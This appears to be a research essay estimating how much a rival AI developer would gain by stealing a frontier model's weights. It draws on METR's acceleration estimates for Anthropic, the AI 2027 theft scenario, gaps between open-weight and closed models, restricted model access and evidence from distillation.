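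The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of its budget. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and it mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

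Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and stronger models have come out since July. But newer models still struggle with this kind of judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82% against that standard. The models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts in research tasks.

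A model that fails at whole projects can still speed up research, because a researcher can choose the question and leave the engineering to the model. But as long as people choose what to test and which results to trust, the speed of those decisions limits the company's progress. There are signs that models are getting better at these decisions too. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice during an investigation and asked its models what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how each investigation turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researchers' choices in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen poorly, the test shows that its models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than its researchers.

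### How fast one company's models are improving

One way to measure the speedup is to check whether a company's models are improving faster, rather than adding up the help each person gets. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

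Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included.

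The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

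Faster progress can also have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Most of this came from models assisting researchers, because the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

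Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

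Anthropic's public estimates rose during the year. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that came with the model, put the effect of AI "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's overall pace. The public version of the company's August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two times and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

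These statements are compatible with staff reporting a fourfold gain in March. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling the speed of research requires a labour multiplier of about 3.5. If Anthropic's "overall pace" also includes progress from more computing power, doubling it requires a progress multiplier of 3 and a labour multiplier of more than 7.

OpenAI has published less on this question. In July 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this isn't in the 81-page system card. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts sharply forward on 10 November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its new dates rest on evidence like METR's, so they shouldn't count as further support for it.

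### A present range

METR's figures describe the total pace, so comparing them with a progress multiplier requires a conversion. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the total pace to 1.8 times what it was. By the formula above, the progress multiplier is 2 × 1.8 − 1 = 2.6. The same steps give about 1.6 for the figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Kwa's analysis of the code written in the spring uses an entirely different method and gives 1.7.

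A defensible range for Anthropic's progress multiplier in late 2026 is about 1.5 to 3, which corresponds to a total pace of 1.25 to 2 and a labour multiplier of roughly 2 to 7. The upper half seems more likely for its newest internal models, since Kwa's figure predates them and assumes that AI helps only with code. METR's baseline is also a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so its comparison slightly understates the gain over having none. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI research may be advancing faster than elsewhere.

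The progress multiplier could be above 3. If the total pace has tripled and AI is the only cause, the multiplier is already 5, the figure Banerjee imagined for a future "GPT-8". However, tripling is the highest pace METR would not find surprising, and any other cause would lower the multiplier.

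## The AI 2027 estimate of what theft would give China

The best-known figures for what a thief would gain come from *AI 2027*, the scenario that defines the progress multiplier. It was published in April 2025 and describes a fictional theft in 2027, so every figure for the theft is a judgement about what was then the future. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* says its forecast for 2027 is much less grounded than its forecast up to the end of 2026.

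### The theft in the story

In AI 2027, the thief is China, whose leading AI company is called DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's new model, Agent-1, gives the company a progress multiplier of 1.5. AI 2027 says that if China stole the weights at that point, the theft "could increase their research speed by nearly 50%", but it doesn't show how this figure was reached. China's leaders suspect that they will manage only one theft, and wonder whether to wait for a better model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps in-house and which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2 in February.

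In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models before the theft and two months behind by August. It still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", and its models give it a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

Dean lists both companies' multipliers in an appendix to his security forecast:

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's |
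|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 97% |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 88% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft has little visible effect on the last column, where DeepCent's share rises from 75% to 80% and then collapses, but the share would have collapsed sooner without the theft. In December 2026, DeepCent has roughly the multiplier that OpenBrain had six months earlier. In April 2027, two months after the theft, DeepCent has a multiplier of 4, which OpenBrain reached in March. In August it has a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reached in June.

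Dean gives no figures for a world without the theft, but they can be roughly estimated from the table. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, and OpenBrain's multiplier grew steadily between the dates in the table, DeepCent's multiplier would have been about 1.9 in April and 3.5 in August. With the theft, it is 4 in April and 10 in August. The theft therefore makes DeepCent's algorithmic progress about twice as fast in April and nearly three times as fast by August, far more than the speedup the scenario gives for Agent-1.

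The stolen weights don't account for all of this. Chinese spies have been sending home OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, and Dean puts the number of OpenBrain employees leaking to China at 20 in December 2026, three in April 2027 and one in August. Before the last of them is caught, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. DeepCent has also trained Agent-2 further by then. But the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, which Dean expects to slow DeepCent by 10% in August and 40% in December.

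Russia also steals secrets in AI 2027, but it gains little from them because it has no notable project of its own to use them in. China gains so much partly because it already has a large research programme.

The theft also does less to equalise the two companies than the fall in DeepCent's lag from six months to two suggests, because a month in August 2027 contains far more progress than a month in 2026. In the six months to December 2026, OpenBrain makes about 11 months' worth of algorithmic progress, measured at the speed of researchers without AI. In the two months to August 2027, as its multiplier climbs from 10 to 25, it makes about 33 months' worth. By this measure, DeepCent is three times as far behind after the theft as before it, though it would have been about 55 months behind if its lag had stayed at six calendar months. These figures ignore diminishing returns, which AI 2027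 predicts will eventually set in and which would shrink the later figures most.

### Four premises behind "nearly 50%"

The claim about Agent-1 is the simplest in the scenario and the one most easily carried over to real companies. It follows from four premises:

1. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.
2. Without the theft, China's researchers would get almost no speedup from AI.
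3. Agent-1 would help China's researchers as much as it helps OpenBrain's.
4. China could run Agent-1 on a large enough scale, and could start soon after stealing it.

Let A be the owner's multiplier and B the multiplier the rival gets from the best model it can use without stealing. Let f be the share of the owner's speedup that the rival would get from the stolen model, so that f is 1 if the rival can use it just as well and just as widely. The marginal gain is then

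m = (1 + f × (A − 1)) / B

With A at 1.5, f at 1 and B at 1, the gain is exactly 50%, so "nearly 50%" needs B to be just above 1. The only figure in Dean's table that fits is DeepCent's multiplier for December 2024, which was 1.02 and gives a gain of 47%. That was around when AI 2027 was being written, but the estimate is for early 2026, and the same table puts DeepCent at 1.15 by December 2025.

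The table below applies the formula to the scenario's own numbers. The last column converts the results to the overall pace of model improvement, assuming as before that half of progress comes from algorithms.

| Case | A | B | f | Faster algorithmic progress | Faster total pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, no earlier help from AI | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Agent-1, DeepCent's help in December 2024 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1 | 47% | 24% |
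| Agent-1, DeepCent's help in December 2025 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1 | 30% | 16% |
| The same, with half the benefit | 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 9% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's best model in December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Agent-2, DeepCent's help in December 2026 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 100% | 60% |

Correcting for the help China already has reduces the gain from stealing Agent-1 by two-fifths. If China also got only half the benefit that OpenBrain does, the theft would make its models improve 5% faster. Stealing Agent-2 still doubles the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic progress after the same correction for existing help, because Agent-2 is much further ahead of anything DeepCent has.

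The first of the four premises has held up best. The scenario's figure of 2 for December 2026 is within the likely range for Anthropic.

### The help China already had

AI 2027 undermines the second premise within a few lines of the "nearly 50%" claim. In the same months of early 2026, several competitors' models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's previous public model. One of them is open-weight, so DeepCent could download a model at least as good as Agent-0. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which lets anyone with an account use the model that China is supposed to want to steal.

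It is reasonable to expect some gain from stealing Agent-1 rather than using it through an account. An account would expose DeepCent's code to OpenBrain, which could also cut off its access. OpenBrain also keeps improving Agent-1 in-house, and by January 2027 the latest version doubles OpenBrain's pace, so a thief who took the newest copy would get more than the public could buy. But these advantages don't justify a gain of nearly 50%, because the open-weight model avoids both problems with an account, and B already includes the help DeepCent has, whatever its source.

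The correction also grows with time. By December 2026 DeepCent has a multiplier of 1.5 without having stolen any weights, the same multiplier Agent-1 gave OpenBrain at the start of the year. Stealing that early version would by then not speed up DeepCent's research at all. The estimate depends more on how much help Chinese developers actually get from open-weight and rented models than on the exact size of the owner's multiplier.

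### Fewer chips and a different company

The third premise is that Agent-1 would be as useful to China as to its owner. There is reason to doubt this, because Agent-1 is good at AI research partly because OpenBrain could train it on the company's own large codebase, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. DeepCent's code is different, and much of it has to run on chips that don't work with the standard software for Nvidia chips. A stolen model would probably still be useful to DeepCent, but it would be working with unfamiliar code.

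AI 2027's figures for 2027 give further reason to doubt the premise. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and the DeepCent-led group uses almost half of that. When China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute. Six months later DeepCent is still moving at half speed, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to the shortage of chips. If chips matter this much in 2027, a thief short of them in 2026 should also have gained less from Agent-1 than its owner did, yet the "nearly 50%" is barely reduced to account for this.

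How large should the discount be? Half the leader's pace doesn't mean half the gain from theft, because a company with few chips is slow with or without a stolen model. Greenblatt's rule, under which research speed is labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, separates the two effects. Suppose that AI copies do nearly all the research and DeepCent has half as many copies and half as much compute for experiments. Its speed relative to OpenBrain's is then

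0.5^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 0.5

which happens to be what the scenario reports. But the shortage of compute for experiments, which accounts for a factor of 0.73, would have slowed DeepCent anyway, so it cancels out of the marginal gain. Only the shortage of copies, a factor of 0.68, makes the stolen model itself less useful.

DeepCent could avoid much of even that loss. In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading company in 2027 to use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and about 35% for their experiments. A company with half the compute could run as many copies as the leader by doubling the share it uses for them, say from 6% to 12%, leaving slightly less for experiments. On the scenario's assumptions, a lack of chips is a strong reason to think DeepCent would stay behind OpenBrain, but a weaker reason to think it would gain little from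 the theft.

The fourth premise, that the thief can use the model widely and soon, is more believable for Agent-2 than for Agent-1. After the theft, DeepCent "scrambles" to get Agent-2 running efficiently on a mixture of chips that are, on average, worse than OpenBrain's and harder to connect. According to AI 2027, this is mostly a matter of effort and testing, which Agent-2 can do itself, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do. By then China has spent more than half a year pooling its companies' researchers, data and chips, and has 40% of its AI compute in a single zone built for the purpose.

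None of this existed in early 2026, when a thief would have had Agent-1. The Chinese government had not yet committed itself, the country's chips were spread among separate companies, and Agent-1 would have been less capable than Agent-2 of managing its own installation. A slow installation would also have reduced the value of the theft. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March, a month after losing Agent-2, so if DeepCent had taken three months to get its stolen model working, that model would already have been out of date.

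### Criticisms and revisions

In the summer of 2025, critics of the scenario first challenged its multiplier. They argued that nobody knew how much a somewhat better coding model would speed up research, since large companies already have plenty of good engineers and writing code is seldom what slows research down. Defenders answered that in the forecast, AI removes the delay in coding experiments, but people must still design them and wait for them to run. The scenario does assume a severe bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. The critics were right that the multipliers were guesses in April 2025, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the early ones were about right.

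Critics also objected that AI 2027 overstated the importance of computing power, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had outdone Meta's Llama 4 with less of it. If they are right, DeepCent should have done better with Agent-2 than the scenario allows, and the theft would matter more. The defence was that people came up with the designs that made DeepSeek's models good, but once models do the thinking, a company with more chips has more researchers as well as more experiments. This seems right for the scenario's 2027, though much less so for its early 2026, when people still do most of the research.

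Some readers also thought it naive to assume that China would manage only one theft. One author agreed that China might very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and called the choice a toss-up.

AI Futures Project has revised its timeline more than once. In July 2025 it moved its median date for a superhuman coder, a model that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, a year and a half later. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Agent-1 and Agent-2 both come before full automation, so a smaller speedup in that period means a lower A and a smaller gain from theft. The group then brought its dates sharply forward again in November 2026. By that time it had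 also published a newer scenario, *AI 2040*, which is mentioned in the introduction to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland about the original scenario.

The gain from stealing a model depends on how fast the owner's models are improving. If the rival is six months behind and can use a stolen model as well as its owner, its marginal gain is the factor by which the owner's multiplier has grown in the past six months. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier grows by about a quarter in the first half of 2026 and by a factor of about 2.7 between October 2026 and April 2027, so closing a six-month gap helps the rival much more in the second period. If models improve more slowly than AI 2027 assumes, stealing a model six months ahead would help the rival less, even if that model eventually matches every ability the scenario gives Agent-2.

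## What the rival could already use without stealing

AI 2027's figure for Agent-1 is too high because it leaves out the help China already had, and other estimates can go wrong in the same way. The general argument has four steps:

1. The gain from theft is the difference between the rival's research speed with the stolen model and the speed it would have had anyway.
2. Without the stolen model, the rival would use the best model it could get some other way.
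3. That model would already speed up its research.
4. So the rival gains less than the owner's progress multiplier suggests.

If the rival can use the stolen model as well as its owner does, the formula for the marginal gain shortens to

m = A / B

with A for the stolen model's multiplier and B for that of the rival's best alternative, as before. If A is 1.5 and B is 1.3, the gain is 1.5 / 1.3 = 1.15, or about 15%. If A is 3 and B is 1.5, the rival's research doubles in speed. Only the ratio matters, so a model with a multiplier of 15 would also add just 15% for a rival that already had 13.

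The first two steps are hard to dispute. The strength of the argument depends on the size of B, which depends on how good the rival's other models are.

### The best free models in late 2026

Open-weight models put a floor under B, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Most of the best ones are Chinese.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of resampled datasets. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the gap would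 have been six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates the best models have gained since September 2024.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

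p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit the models' test results and compares models on that scale. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task as DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap of about six months between the closed models and GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June.

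How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open-weight models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. The gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

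Measurements from the autumn mostly fall between these figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning in September, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might be growing to nine months, as American companies made distillation harder and the US government tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. On an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

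By contrast, the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on a test called LiveBench, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But a gap in scores doesn't convert easily into months. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more marks. This is also only one test, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best released American ones.

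### Test scores and research ability

None of these tests directly measures how much a model would speed up AI research, and the gap between models may be wider on that measure. Easy tests no longer separate the models. For example, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored about 99% on one set of competition mathematics problems. PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, is much closer to the daily work of an AI company than those problems are. CAISI's PortBench scores were 42% for GLM-5.2, 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

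Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind on long tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, with a longer lag on long tasks than on narrow ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a simulated 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28 or 29. Research projects are longer still, and an early mistake can invalidate the work that follows.

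The measured gaps may also be wider than the real ones. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests, which may raise its models' scores. *How far behind are open models?* gives both as possible sources of error. Neither explains CAISI's results on PortBench, because CAISI wrote that test and ran the open-weight models on its own servers.

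Using a worse model may also slow a research team less than the model's scores suggest, as long as people supervise it closely. One reader of the same analysis, who had both Claude Opus 4.6 and a small open-weight model, sometimes chose the small one because it forced them to follow the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models from the summer, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable.

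A Chinese developer may have better models than the published ones. Alibaba sells access to its larger Qwen 4 model but hasn't released the weights, and any developer may be using a newer model internally. For a company like DeepSeek, B is the multiplier from its own best internal model, which outsiders haven't measured.

The gap in research ability is probably closer to nine months than six for work that people hand over entirely to a model. The gap may matter much less for work they supervise step by step.

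### How soon a free equivalent arrives

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a model comparable to the stolen one may be free to download within months. If so, the thief gets the model only months earlier than a rival that waited, and is no better off after that.

The free model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 about six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. A rival would have had to wait longer for a free match to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic didn't put on general sale when it announced the model in April 2026. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted that a Chinese model as good as Mythos would arrive "within months". Somebody who stole Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had well over six months' use of it before a free model caught up.

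The value of a stolen model doesn't last until the free equivalent arrives and then vanish; it shrinks throughout. If the length of task the best models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured, a model six months ahead of the free ones can do tasks

2^(6 / 3.6) = 3.2

times as long. If the free models improve at the same pace, the advantage is down to 1.6 times after 3.6 months and gone after six.

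Suppose the stolen model starts by making the rival's research 50% faster than its best alternative would, and the alternative catches up at a steady percentage rate over six months. In that time, the rival does nine months' worth of research at its original pace, compared with 7.4 months' worth without the theft, so the average gain is about 22%. The gain lasts longer if the free models are falling further behind, which they may be, based on the autumn figures.

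### Renting the owner's model

A rival can also pay for access to the released model, which is six to nine months ahead of any free model. Paying for access has an advantage over theft, because the owner supplies the chips that run the model.

But a paying customer may not get the same model as the owner's staff. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, had added safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also had safeguards against use in AI research. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post about outside researchers' access to the best models, a contributor wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to Fable without these safeguards. Another contributor, from METR, said that always being subject to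 them would seriously harm METR's ability to measure AI's research skills.

A rival developer is unlikely to get the restrictions lifted if friendly safety researchers can't. It could still use the model for ordinary programming, which is a large part of research, if it accepted the usual risks of renting from a competitor. For a Chinese company, B is probably between the multiplier from the best open-weight model and the multiplier the owner's staff get from the released model.

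### Models that the owner doesn't sell

Defenders of the high estimates can accept all of this and still argue, as Banerjee does, that the important risk is theft of an unreleased model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes the same argument, noting that each model behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude stays in-house for months before release. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but didn't plan to release it for months.

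*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. Open-weight models are six to nine months behind public ones, so if a rival had only open-weight models, the best internal model it could steal would be nine to fifteen months ahead of them.

The little evidence available to test that guess is mixed. Mythos Preview was a "striking leap" in test scores, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April. Yet OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the two models' scores on PortBench were too close to show which was better. On CAISI's eight other tests, Mythos Preview scored higher on four, two of them by a clear margin, and slightly lower on the other four. For some kinds of work, a rival could have rented a model about as good from another company within three weeks.

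By August, Anthropic had another internal model, Model 2. Its staff used it heavily for coding and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

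The largest reported difference comes from Anthropic's staff, who estimated in the autumn that they were twice as productive with the best internal model as they had reported being with Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling the labour multiplier makes algorithmic progress 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. A rival that already had full use of Mythos 5 would get that speedup from stealing the newer model if the staff's estimates were right, but people in such polls often overstate their productivity.

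A rough estimate for late 2026 can start from the progress multiplier of 2.6 that METR's study implies for Anthropic. Kwa's analysis gave 1.7 for the spring. If the rival's best alternative is as useful as what Anthropic had then, stealing the newest internal model gives

2.6 / 1.7 = 1.5

If the rival is closer to a year behind, B might be 1.3, which AI 2027 guessed for the leading company at the end of 2025. The gain would then be 2.6 / 1.3 = 2. If we also count progress from computing power, the rival's models would improve about 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.6 times as fast in the second. The growth from 1.7 to 2.6 is uncertain because the two figures come from different methods.

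These figures also assume that the rival benefits as much from each model as Anthropic does. If a shortage of chips halved the benefit of every model the rival runs, the stolen model's multiplier would fall from 2.6 to 1.8 and the alternative's from 1.7 to 1.35, so the gain would be a factor of 1.33 rather than 1.5. The gain shrinks much more if only the stolen model is affected. If the rival gets the full benefit of the alternative, which it is familiar with, but half the benefit of the stolen model, the gain is 1.8 / 1.7, or about 6%.

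If a capable rival steals the newest internal model, comparing that model with existing ones cuts the apparent gain from 160% to between 50% and 100%. Stealing a released model that the rival could have rented would add much less.

### When a small lead in ability is worth a lot

The other reply is that the ratio of A to B may rise steeply once models can do most research tasks alone. Suppose AI does a share s of a research team's work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The labour multiplier is then

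L = 1 / (1 − s)

If the rival's own model can do 30% of the work and the stolen one 45%, the labour multiplier rises from 1.43 to 1.82, a gain of 27%. If the figures are 80% and 95%, the multiplier rises from 5 to 20, a gain of 300%. The stolen model can do an extra 15% of the total work in both cases, but in the second that is three-quarters of the work the rival's own model can't do. Limited computing power for experiments shrinks both gains. By Greenblatt's rule, algorithmic progress would be 14% faster in the first case and about 110% faster in the second.

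*Model access for third-parties* illustrates the effect with figures from the AI Futures Project's model. The first three columns of numbers below show the factor by which AI speeds up software research, and the last two show the leader's factor divided by the follower's.

| Date in the forecast | Newest model | Three months behind | Six months behind | Gain from closing three months | Gain from closing six months |
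|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 | 189 |

In June 2028 the model has just automated coding. By February 2029 it can outdo top experts, and by May it is superintelligent. The author put question marks beside the 2 and the 1.5. The author also warned that the table would overstate the gap for safety researchers, because AI speeds up their work less than it speeds up software research, but that warning doesn't apply to a rival AI company.

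The later rows depend on a forecast that progress will keep accelerating, and nobody has observed anything like them. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, but the evidence up to the autumn of 2026 fits the top row best. According to METR, Anthropic's models still mostly assist the company's researchers. As long as that is true, a six-month lead speeds up research by tens of per cent, or perhaps doubles its speed.

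If models become able to automate research, the rival's alternatives to theft are likely to get worse. As AI Frontiers points out, a company with such a model has a strong reason not to sell it to competitors. *Model access for third-parties* says it is more likely than not that companies will not widely release superhuman AI researchers before reaching superintelligence. In that case, a rival could not rent such a model or train on its answers, and would have to develop its own, wait for an open-weight equivalent or steal one.

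## Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of released American models since at least late 2024, on a very large scale. This practice, called distillation, isn't possible with a model that its owner keeps in-house. It is the closest thing to stealing a model's abilities that outsiders can observe. A thief would keep stolen weights secret, but these companies publish many of their models, and independent testers measure them. Distillation therefore provides the best available evidence of how much copying speeds up a rival.

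### How a student learns from answers

Distillation repeats the small training step that makes any language model, but on text the teacher wrote. The student reads a question, predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and shifts its weights after each error. If the teacher wrote the token y and the student had given it a probability of q(y), the loss is

L = −log q(y)

The loss is zero if the student gave y a probability of 1, and it grows as q(y) falls. A few billion tokens of answers can teach the student how to go about a task, but not a language and general knowledge from nothing, so it must already be a decent language model.

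According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), "distillation" originally meant training on the probability the teacher gives to every possible token, not just on the finished text. The loss is then

L = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the teacher's probability for it. Suppose the teacher gives one token 60%, another 30% and a third 10%. A customer who asks once sees one token. To learn the 30% to within about 5 percentage points, the customer would have to sample that same position about 84 times. Someone with the weights can read off all three numbers in a single pass.

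A teacher model's reasoning is more useful for training a student model than its answers are, because it shows every step towards what may be, in a mathematics problem, a single number. This is why owners hide the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

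A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that its own model could learn from the grades by trial and error. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, however, describes most distillation as fairly harmless data processing, in which a developer uses many tokens to refine existing text into a few good ones. According to the same article, the benefits are likely to be very uneven, and largest in areas where the student's developer has no training process of its own.

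### What the student misses

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its own reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader and easier set of problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
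|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student got about nine-tenths of its teacher's score on AIME, and the smallest got little more than a third. The 7-billion-weight student's score was less than 5% below R1's on MATH but 31% below it on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. Small students seem to learn how to solve problems more easily than they learn facts. Epoch AI sees the same weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the larger versions on tasks that require a lot of recall.

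A student model also learns only what its training questions cover. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to practise on its own. Epoch AI concludes that companies with little compute will still need to build practice environments and run this training themselves.

### What the weights would add

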